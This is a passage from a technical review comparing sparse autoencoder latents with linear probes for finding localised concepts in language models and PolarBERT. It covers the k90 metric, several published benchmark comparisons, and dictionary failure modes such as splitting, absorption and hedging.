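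The published gaps are conservative for a second reason. Jedryszek and colleagues scored the probes on held-out proteins but used the same data to choose the best latent and to score it, which favours the latent. This advantage is probably small for helices, which have tens of thousands of labelled residues, but it can be large for rare labels. Only 26 residues in one of their data sets are labelled phosphoserine, and the best of 2,048 latents can fit so few examples by luck. To estimate how much luck contributes, they shifted the labels along the sequence, which destroys any real match, and searched for the best latent again.

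Missing labels make the scores of both probes and latents too low. SwissProt, a hand-curated database, marks helices only where experiments have established them. The raw probe's best F1 for helices in the trunk is 0.41 against SwissProt's annotations, instead of 0.85. But 90% of the residues counted as false positives are helices according to DSSP. A latent's low score against such labels therefore doesn't show that the dictionary represents the concept poorly.

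### Why k90 is an upper bound

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call their k90 values upper bounds because LARS is greedy: at each step it adds the latent that looks best given those already chosen. A better set may exist that does not contain the first choice. Suppose there are three latents (leaving out thresholds),

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

x₃ = c + e

where c and n have a variance of 1, e has a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent. On its own, x₃ predicts c best, with an R² of 0.67, so LARS takes it first. It then adds x₁, which raises the R² to 0.75, and finally x₂, which raises it to 1. The resulting k90 is 3. But x₁ and x₂ alone give an R² of 1, so the true answer is 2. With a thousand latents there are many more chances to go wrong in this way. Trying only a few values of k pushes the reported number up further.

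The bound holds only for one dictionary and for the score that its full-latent probe reaches. For charge concentration, the target is 90% of 0.51, or 0.46, which is about three quarters of the raw probe's score. If the target were 90% of the raw probe's score, it would be 0.54, and even a probe on all 1,024 latents would miss it. A dictionary that loses much of a concept can have a small k90 because its target is low.

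k90 also depends on the measure. Suppose a concept consists of 20 equally common subtypes, each with a latent that is active on that subtype and never on anything else, and that positives and negatives are balanced. If k of the 20 latents are in use, they cover a share r = k/20 of the positives. The R² is then r/(2 − r), the F1 is 2r/(1 + r), and the AUROC is 0.5 + r/2. All three equal 1 when every latent is included, but to reach 0.9 takes 19 latents for R², 17 for F1 and 16 for AUROC. The AUROC figure is lowest because AUROC starts at 0.5, so that 0.9 is only 80% of the way from chance to perfection.

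### How correlated latents blur the count

If two latents are exact copies, the second adds nothing once the probe has the first. Other latents may therefore carry the concept even when k90 is 1. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons because they are redundant. They recommend removing the selected neurons and repeating the search until the score drops.

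Event quality in PolarBERT seems to be such a case. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues sorted events into ten groups by their share of auxiliary pulses and averaged each latent's activation within each group. As the share rose, the average fell almost steadily in 194 latents and rose almost steadily in another 135. Nearly a third of the dictionary thus varies with this share, most of them too weakly to pass validation, while latent 640 alone is a good classifier. The concept is localised in the sense that one latent predicts it well, but it is not confined to that latent.

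Noisy copies, by contrast, make k90 large. Suppose each of 1,024 latents equals c plus its own independent noise with a variance of 9. One latent then gives an R² of 0.1, ten give 0.53, and all 1,024 give 0.99. The k90 is 75, which looks like a complicated joint code, even though each latent is just the concept plus noise. If the latents share some of their noise, averaging removes less of it and k90 changes again.

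Correlation between latents also makes the selected set unstable. When two latents are nearly interchangeable, changing a few events in the discovery set can change which one is selected first. The list of latents then changes, though k90 may hardly change, so the list is a poor guide to which latents belong to the concept.

Even with independent latents, the same k90 can arise in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "is an athlete". One neuron may predict it badly while several together predict it well, either because each responds to a mixture of unrelated things or because each responds to the players of one sport. To distinguish these cases, Gurnee and colleagues check which neurons are active together. If there is one neuron for each sport, a given athlete activates only one of them. That test fails for a concept such as "living female footballer", which combines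 three simpler ones. If "living", "female" and "footballer" each have their own neuron, all three neurons are active together, as they would be in a joint code, even though each simpler concept is localised.

For a sparse dictionary, it also helps to count how many of the selected latents are active on one input. If the 256 latents selected for vertical spread in PolarBERT are active as often as the average latent, only about four of them are nonzero at a time. The probe then adds up a few values for each event, from different latents for different events, as it would if each latent covered a small part of the range of vertical spread.

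## Comparisons on language models

Most large comparisons of latents and raw probes use language models, for which researchers have hundreds of labelled concepts and several public collections of SAEs. These comparisons usually test whether latents make a better classifier, not whether a single latent captures the concept. Even if every concept had its own perfect latent, a raw probe with enough labels could classify just as well. Latents can also be useful for a concept that is spread over hundreds of them.

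### Do latents improve a set of classifiers?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest practical test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no data sets. These covered questions such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the last token's activation vector from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where methods using raw activations did best. Their dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. For each data set, they ranked the latents by the difference in average activation between the "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128.

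They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To measure what latents add, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. They recorded the chosen method's test AUROC, first with only the raw methods available and then with the latent probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the simulated practitioner chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding the latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

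They then made the task harder in four ways, hoping that latents would help where a raw probe is difficult to train.

| Condition | What changed | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight data sets with altered test examples, such as translations | Often worse than raw logistic regression |

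Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are noisy or the data has shifted, so in those conditions the study compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression. The study also repeated every test on Llama-3.1-8B, except those with shifted data, and found similar results.

The result with plentiful labels is weak evidence about localisation, because a raw probe should win there anyway. The result with few labels is more informative, since a good latent could then beat the raw probe if the labels were enough to find it, but very few labels may not be. With five positive and five negative examples, an uninformative score without ties has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive above every negative, so about 60 of 16,000 such scores would look perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most methods had perfect validation scores when there were very few examples.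 The missing gain could therefore mean that the dictionary had no good latent, or that there were too few labels to identify it. They also concede that even a dictionary of the network's true concepts might have only a mild advantage over a raw probe.

For almost every data set, the score rose as the number of latents in the probe increased from 1 to 512, usually smoothly but sometimes with a sudden jump. Dictionaries with more active latents per input gave better probes, while the dictionary's total number of latents hardly mattered. Like a large k90, a smooth rise does not show how the latents share the concept.

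### Concepts that one latent nearly captures

The results behind these averages vary widely between concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent for each data set. From a dictionary of 131,000 latents, they considered the 128 with the largest difference in mean activation between classes. The table compares some of these latents with raw logistic regression on the same data sets. The researchers chose interesting examples, so the table does not show how common each kind of result is.

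| Concept | Best latent, AUROC | Raw probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Clickbait | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Question about a cause | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | 0.995 |
| Spam message | 0.907 | 0.999 |
| Text written by an AI | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| Headline from the Trump years | 0.812 | 0.987 |
| Question about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | 0.985 |

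The latent for "living room" is almost as good as the probe on the English test sentences, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of them. It was not active on the French phrase at all, and among the languages tested it was most active on English. The dictionary has therefore localised an English phrase. A test on English sentences cannot show whether the network also represents living rooms independently of language.

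A latent can also score well by using a shortcut. One latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic data sets, and 1.000 on a data set for identifying short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it separates the news texts by length. The latent for AI-written text was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation, because the AI texts in that data set more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The raw probe seems to have used the same shortcut, since its highest scores on ordinary text were also on punctuation. Both latents may well be local codes, but for length and punctuation rather than the labelled concepts.

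Bad labels can make a good latent look weak. CoLA is a standard data set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The best latent Kantamneni and colleagues found for it, in the dictionary with 1 million latents, had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the data set labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." When Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

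On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the majority verdict more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe agreed more often than the raw probe. The single-latent method uses labels only to select the latent and set its cut-off, so it has little opportunity to fit errors in them. A raw probe can fit those errors, which will raise its score if the test labels contain the same kinds of error. The resulting gap between the two scores would make the concept look more distributed than it is. This evidence is only suggestive, because the corrected labels came from language models, which also make mistakes.

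Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found a small gap between latents and probes across many concepts. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from descriptions that a language model had written for Gemma Scope latents. For each concept they used 144 texts for training and about 72 for testing, half of them with the concept and half without. Some of the test texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. These are the average AUROCs on the test texts:

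| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

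The first method uses the direction from the average activation vector of the negative examples to that of the positive ones. It involves no training, only computing the two averages, yet it does as well as the trained probe.

The best latent according to the training labels scores only about 0.02 below the probe, while the latent whose description supplied the concept scores about 0.25 below it. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from picking the wrong latent for the texts. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. A researcher who finds a latent by searching the descriptions could conclude that a concept is distributed when a different latent predicts it well.

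The gap is small in this test but could be much larger for abstract concepts chosen without looking at the latents. All the concepts in the test came from descriptions of latents, so single latents are likely to capture them. The concepts are also easy to recognise from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words, without using the network, scores 0.914.

### Harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a more abstract concept, whether a user's request has harmful intent. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. A shifted test set of 3,850 prompts contained requests from other sources and kinds of rewording absent from training. Some of the rewording disguised harmful requests and some made alarming text harmless, so alarming words alone were not enough to identify harmful intent.

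The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set, which overfitting cannot explain. The dictionary therefore had no single latent that matched these labels. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. Probes on these small sets of latents also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the shifted prompts.

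Smith and colleagues had expected probes on a few meaningful latents to do better on shifted prompts, because such probes should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The probes they trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored only 0.0018 below the raw probe on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 below it on the shifted ones, so testing only on ordinary prompts would have missed most of the loss.

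The larger loss may mean, as they suggest, that the SAE discards relevant information. Alternatively, the reconstructions may still contain the information while the probe no longer learns the right direction from the training prompts.

Smith and colleagues also finetuned the dictionary on chats, because Gemma Scope's training data did not include the model's own replies. This closed about half of the gap to the raw probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe. The finetuning did not change the network or its encoding of harmful intent, so at least that part of the original gap was due to the dictionary.

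They suggest several explanations for the rest. The network may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many simpler concepts, such as danger and violence. The labels may partly reflect the subjective judgement of the people who wrote the labelling rules. Or the network may represent the concept, or its main components, along directions that the dictionary has missed or learned badly. Only the first explanation would make the concept distributed in the network, and these experiments cannot distinguish it from the others.

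Latents that did not capture the concept were still useful in this study for finding flaws in the data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar differences before running the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the raw probe too, since it could otherwise have relied on the same shortcuts.

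### Combining latents across tokens

Apart from *AXBENCH*, the comparisons so far read the concept mainly from one token, but evidence for a concept can appear anywhere in a text. Anthropic's 2024 study *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, one of the main pieces of evidence in favour of latents, took each latent's highest activation over all the tokens of a text (max-pooling) and trained a classifier on these values. On a synthetic data set about biological weapons, the classifier did slightly better than a probe on raw activations.

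Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the raw probe in that study was too weak, because the Anthropic researchers pooled the raw activations as they had pooled the latents, by taking the highest value of each. This makes sense for latents, whose high values tend to mean that something is present. But the residual stream has no special axes, so a neuron's highest value there may have no particular meaning.

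Kantamneni and colleagues tested max-pooling on a random selection of their own data sets, with 128 latents. Latents at the last token had beaten the raw methods on 2.2% of the data sets, and pooled latents beat last-token raw methods on 19.6%. They then added a raw probe that can also read every token. It learns two directions, q and v, and computes

score = α₁(v·x₁) + α₂(v·x₂) + …,

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The weights α are positive and add up to 1, and each is proportional to the exponential of q·xₜ. The direction q thus determines how much each token counts, and v reads the concept from it. With this probe among the raw methods, latents won on only 8.7% of the data sets. The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 data sets for which they list scores, so they rest on very few wins.

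Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, report better results for latents. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million latents, 64 of them active per token. They took activations from about three quarters of the way through the network and tried to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on 1,000 max-pooled latents generally had a higher AUROC than raw probes on the last token. The exception was sentiment, where pooled latents did worse when labels were scarce. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help.

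The advantage seems to come from using more tokens rather than from sparsity. Tillman and Mossing got equally good results when they pooled the latents' scores before the selection rule had set most of them to zero. At any one token, these scores are linear functions of the activation vector, so a raw probe could compute them too. But the last-token probe could not collect evidence from earlier tokens. Tillman and Mossing suspect that for sentiment the last token already contains most of the signal, so the other tokens mainly add noise.

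Another experiment by Tillman and Mossing supports the same conclusion. They added a question to the end of each text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a raw probe on the last token of the result. With plenty of labels, the probe worked about as well as pooled latents, and with few labels it generally worked better. They hypothesize that the question makes the network gather the relevant information at the last token. They did not include a raw probe with learned weights for the tokens, so their study does not show whether pooled latents would outperform one.

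The most interesting result for localisation is that ten latents were competitive with 1,000 for detecting harassment when labels were plentiful. Ten out of half a million is a compact representation, though still more than one latent. In two of four comparisons, however, the pooled latents generalised worse than a raw last-token probe that scored similarly on familiar data, most clearly when the training texts were in English and the test texts were not. Some of the selected latents may have been tied to English, like the one for "living room".

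### Parts of speech

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, measured how many latents a concept needs. They ran Llama-3-8B on a corpus of 252,284 English tokens in which every word has one of 17 grammatical tags. They encoded the activations of layer 30 with an SAE of 131,072 latents and fitted a probe with an L1 penalty for each tag. They then ranked the latents by positive probe weight and counted how many they had to take from the top until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of them.

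| Tag | Latents needed |
|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 |
| Punctuation | 7 |
| Determiner | 11 |
| Adposition, such as "in" or "of" | 16 |
| Noun | 34 |
| Verb | 52 |
| Adjective | 81 |

Several of these counts follow from percentages in their appendix. Every tag needed more than one latent, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that groups of latents represent grammatical categories. They also point out that a group can be small simply because its category contains few words. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so separate latents for "and", "or" and "but" would cover most cases without any latent representing the category.

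These counts ignore false positives, so they are not comparable with k90. A latent active on every word would cover any tag by itself. In short test sentences, the groups were active on 94% of the words they should have detected, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

Together the groups contain 498 different latents. A classifier on these latents gave the right tag for 88% of words, compared with 92% for a raw probe on all 4,096 coordinates. The raw probe made a third fewer errors, but the classifier on latents used about an eighth as many inputs, and Bondielli and colleagues call the two comparable. The selected latents clearly carry relevant information, since replacing half of them with random ones lowered accuracy in cross-validation from 87% to 69%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 24%.

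However, a raw probe on the token embeddings also reached 88%. An embedding is the vector for a token before any layer has processed it, so it identifies the token but contains no information about the rest of the sentence. The classifier on the layer 30 latents was therefore no more accurate overall than one given only the token's identity, while the raw probe on layer 30 was more accurate. These latents may mostly encode which word is present, with much of the information from context lost or carried by other latents. Equal accuracy does not prove this, because the two classifiers could make different errors.

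Bondielli and colleagues argue that word identity plays only a minor role. When they gave each word form a random tag as a control, the probe's accuracy fell to 54%, which shows that the probe did not simply memorise a list of words. But the probe could still rely heavily on word identity, because words with the same real tag tend to have similar vectors, which makes real tags easier to learn than random ones even without context.

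### The choice of dictionary and layer

Karvonen and colleagues show how much a single-latent score depends on the dictionary. For SAEBench, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. They focus on probes that use one latent, rather than two or five, because a person reading a dictionary would like each concept to have its own latent. If the score rises sharply when a probe uses more latents, the concept may be split among several latents, or more specific latents may have absorbed part of it.

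Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations by themselves, scored best on this test. They did slightly worse than other designs on the usual reconstruction measures, so the dictionary that reconstructs activations most accurately is not necessarily the best for finding localised concepts. Differences between dictionaries trained on the same activations cannot come from the network, so a low score from one design is weak evidence about how the network encodes a concept.

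Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs using probes on 16 latents. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two results are compatible, because a probe on 16 latents can often recover a concept that a dictionary has split across several of them.

The choice of layer can also put single latents at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because raw methods did best there, and Smith and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing also each used a single layer for their main comparisons. The best layer for a raw probe may not be the best for a latent. In PolarBERT, for example, the latent for an event's depth was at layer 2, so a study that fixed layer 8 would have missed it.

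The *AXBENCH* scores suggest how much the choice of layer can affect the comparison. In both models, the probe did better at the later of the two layers, while the best latent did better at the earlier one. The probe led by 0.035 in each model at the later layer. When each method is scored at its own best layer, the lead shrinks to 0.022 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.018 in Gemma-2-9B. Part of this difference may be due to the concepts, because Wu and colleagues used a different set of 500 for each layer.

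No single layer is best for every concept. When Bondielli and colleagues repeated their count at layers 2, 15 and 30, the number of latents needed for adpositions fell from 71 to 35 to 16. For nouns it rose from 12 to 38, then fell to 34. The total over all tags changed little (530, 501 and 498), so an average over many concepts can hide the effect of the layer.

A fairer comparison would use validation data to choose the layer separately for each method and concept. Searching 40 layers means searching 40 dictionaries, so it becomes even more important to score the chosen latent on new examples. The raw probe would also benefit from a choice of layer, so the gap might not shrink for every concept. If another layer had a good latent, the network would encode the concept locally there, even if it were distributed at the layer the original study tested.

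## When the dictionary divides what the model keeps together

The dictionary can hide a local code, as can the choice of layer. An SAE may spread a concept over many latents, or leave it out, even when the network stores it along a single direction. Researchers can check for this on artificial activation vectors built from directions they chose, but not directly in a language model, because nobody knows which directions the model uses.

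### A gap where every concept has one direction

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates such vectors on a large scale. Its standard data set has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, and each concept is one fixed direction. To make an activation vector, the generator selects which concepts are present, assigns each a strength, and adds up their directions. On average 34 concepts are present at once, and some are hundreds of times as common as others. About two thirds of the concepts are arranged in hierarchies. A concept like "golden retriever" can be present only when its parent, "dog", is present, and concepts with the same parent never occur together.

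They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on these vectors. They matched each latent to the concept with the closest direction and counted the concept as detected whenever the latent was active. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes on the same vectors averaged 0.974, with an AUROC of 0.9999. The probes performed much better even though no concept in the data is distributed over several directions.

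The comparison is slightly uneven. Each probe had a cut-off tuned to maximise its F1, while the latents had a fixed cut-off at zero. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common concepts, and there is no published AUROC for the latents to compare with 0.9999. On the other hand, the matching favours the latents because it pairs each latent with the concept that fits it best, whereas researchers studying a network usually start from a concept. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts have no latent of their own, so the average of 0.88 excludes most concepts.

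Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result might be due to their dictionary being too small. They made it small on purpose, arguing that the SAEs people train on language models also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Nobody can verify that, because the number of concepts is unknown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this objection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents, and set the number of active latents to the true average of 20.

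Three of the four SAE designs still failed. When all concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts, counting a concept as recovered if a latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The plain top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real data, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common concepts.

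Crowding makes this second test harder than the first. A linear probe for one of these concepts would have an AUROC of only a little over 0.9, by the rough calculation used earlier for random directions. SynthSAEBench has much less interference, so the probes are nearly perfect and the latents' shortfall must come from the dictionaries and how they are scored.

### Splitting

A wider dictionary often replaces one general latent with several narrow ones, as dictionary B did for French texts. Suppose 60% of mathematical texts are about algebra and 40% about geometry, and each branch gets its own latent. When used to detect mathematics, the algebra latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The two latents together detect all the mathematical texts, so k90 is 2 instead of 1.

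Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split when adding one more latent to a k-sparse probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. They chose this cut-off after looking at clear cases, such as the letter L, where the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, splitting was more common when fewer latents were active per token. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting much of a problem for interpretation, because the split latents are easy to find and sometimes more useful than a single latent for the whole concept.

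### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary still has a general latent, and the examples that activate it most look right. But the latent stays at zero on some positive examples where a more specific latent is active. Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" along (0, 1).

| Word | Activation vector | One latent per concept | With absorption | Reading along (1, 0) |
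|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | "S" 1 | "S" 1 | 1 |
| short | (1, 1) | "S" 1, "short" 1 | "short" 1.41 | 1 |
| table | (0, 0) | none | none | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three vectors exactly. With absorption, the direction of the "short" latent is (0.71, 0.71), so it also supplies the "starts with S" part. This solution is sparser under either kind of sparsity rule, because it uses one latent instead of two and an activation of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. The "S" latent has to stay at zero for "short", and encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this by giving 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so someone who compared only directions would conclude that the dictionary had captured the concept perfectly.

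Chanin and colleagues tested what causes absorption by training a small SAE on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each got a clean latent. They then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its positive examples, giving a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this arrangement.

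They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but is zero on the word "short", which both the probe and the model handle correctly. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent adds for other words. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only the part orthogonal to the probe's direction made no significant difference. For this word, at least, the main latent's inactivity doesn't mean that the concept is encoded somewhere else.

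Absorption can make k90 large. Suppose the main latent covers 60% of the words that start with S, and 40 latents for particular words each cover another 1%. The best latent has an F1 of 0.75, as in the mathematics example, but reaching 0.9 takes 23 latents instead of two. F1 therefore rises slowly with k, as it would for a genuinely distributed code.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they examined, including some they trained on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. They also stop measuring at layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token, and removing latents at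 the original word no longer affects the answer.

### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have a different fault. With too few latents, one latent may mix several correlated concepts, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. Suppose the model represents thunder along (1, 0) and lightning along (0, 1). Out of 100 texts, 10 mention only thunder, 10 only lightning and 10 both, and the dictionary has a single latent.

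A latent along (1, 0) would rebuild thunder perfectly but leave out lightning, for a total squared error of 20. A latent along (0.71, 0.71) would rebuild the texts that mention both exactly and have an error of 0.5 on each text that mentions only one, for a total of 10. Training therefore favours the mixture. If thunder and lightning never occurred together, and 20 texts mentioned each, both latents would have a total error of 20.

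As a detector of thunder, the mixed latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67, because it also responds to the texts about lightning. If no other latent responds to lightning, a probe on all the latents does no better than this latent alone, so k90 is 1 even though the dictionary no longer separates thunder from lightning. If another latent does respond to lightning, a probe can subtract it, and k90 rises to 2.

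In SynthSAEBench, most of the SAEs explained more of the variance when concepts were more strongly correlated, though their F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would produce this combination, but the effect of correlation was small compared with that of superposition.

### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers choose how many latents are active per input, and choosing too few or too many lowers the score. Suppose a text contains three concepts with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and each has a correct latent. A top-k rule with k = 2 drops the weakest. If a concept is the weakest of the three in a third of the texts that contain it, its latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.67. With k = 4, the SAE can activate a fourth latent whose concept is absent, which lowers that latent's precision.

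Raising k increased recall and reduced precision in both SynthSAEBench and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For first letters, Chanin and colleagues got the best F1 with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against treating these as the right values, because the results also vary from letter to letter. The best number of active latents may therefore differ between concepts.

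If k is too low, the rule can drop a weak concept, and the other latents can replace it only if they happen to be correlated with it. Most of the loss then usually appears as a difference between the raw probe and the full-latent probe rather than as a large k90, which may stay small. Changing k after training doesn't necessarily repair the dictionary. In an earlier paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that training with the wrong number of active latents produces wrong directions.

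### Wrong directions or a wrong encoder?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates the two with classical sparse coding, which has no trained encoder. For each activation vector x, it searches for the code z that minimises

½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where W holds the dictionary directions. The search takes a hundred or more small steps per vector, whereas an SAE computes its code in one.

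*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested sparse coding on artificial data with 10 concepts present at a time. When given the true directions, sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the data contained enough information to identify them. When given an SAE's directions, it did no better than that SAE's own encoder in most cases. With either method, the average correlation between the true concepts and the matching latents was about 0.15 to 0.4. When sparse coding learned its own directions, the correlation was about 0.75 to 0.95 on smaller problems. The paper concludes that the directions are the limiting factor.

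The top-k SAE fits this conclusion less well. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with those directions reached a correlation of about 0.87. The SAE's own codes levelled off at around 0.4 in another experiment of the same size, which suggests that its encoder also contributed to the error. With 5,000 concepts, every method, including sparse coding, failed to find the right directions. The top-k SAE activated the correct number of latents, but only about 3% were the right ones.

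*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also compares the methods on real activations from eight text-classification data sets. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over three seeds.

| Model | Raw probe | All SAE latents | All sparse-coding latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding's lead on Pythia is too small to be strong evidence. On Gemma, it beat the SAE on all eight data sets and the raw probe on six. Both Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so the SAE's deficit of one percentage point against the raw probe is not inherent in sparse codes. But these probes used all the latents together, so the results don't show whether sparse coding gives better single latents in a real model. They also don't test new combinations of concepts, where the largest failures occurred in the artificial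 experiments.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same activations often find different latents, as PolarBERT's four dictionaries showed, which suggests that the latents are not simply the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues cite a similar result for language models from a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

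Their own measurements also suggest that retraining adds more variation than the test does. For a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy of the best single latent was 0.721, with a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds. That standard deviation is about three times the 0.009 that Chanin measured on one fixed SAE, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different dictionaries.

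SAE directions begin as random vectors, which may be part of the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues tracked how far the directions turned in one SAE. After 5% of training, most had barely moved, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. A run with another seed starts from other vectors and could settle on a different solution that reconstructs about as well. The published measurements of how far the directions turned stop at 10% of training, so they may have moved much further later.

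Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take their measure of recovery from Song and colleagues (2025), who argue in a position paper that work on SAEs should prioritize features that are consistent across runs. Consistent latents would be easier to compare and build on, but they could still be wrong, since the same error may occur in every run.

### Good latents from random directions

A dictionary can hide a local code, but researchers can also make the opposite error of finding a fairly good latent and concluding that the network has a direction for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested for this error by training dictionaries with one part fixed at its random starting values.

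In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that rebuild the activation vector stay random while the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent's encoder direction stays random, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder. A third version, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction turn slightly but keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any soft-frozen latent can reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

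They then ran SAEBench's test of the best single latent on Gemma-2-2B. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on this test. For the frozen decoder and encoder, the table shows results for the better of two ways of drawing the random directions.

| Layer and design | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
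| Layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| Layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.701 |

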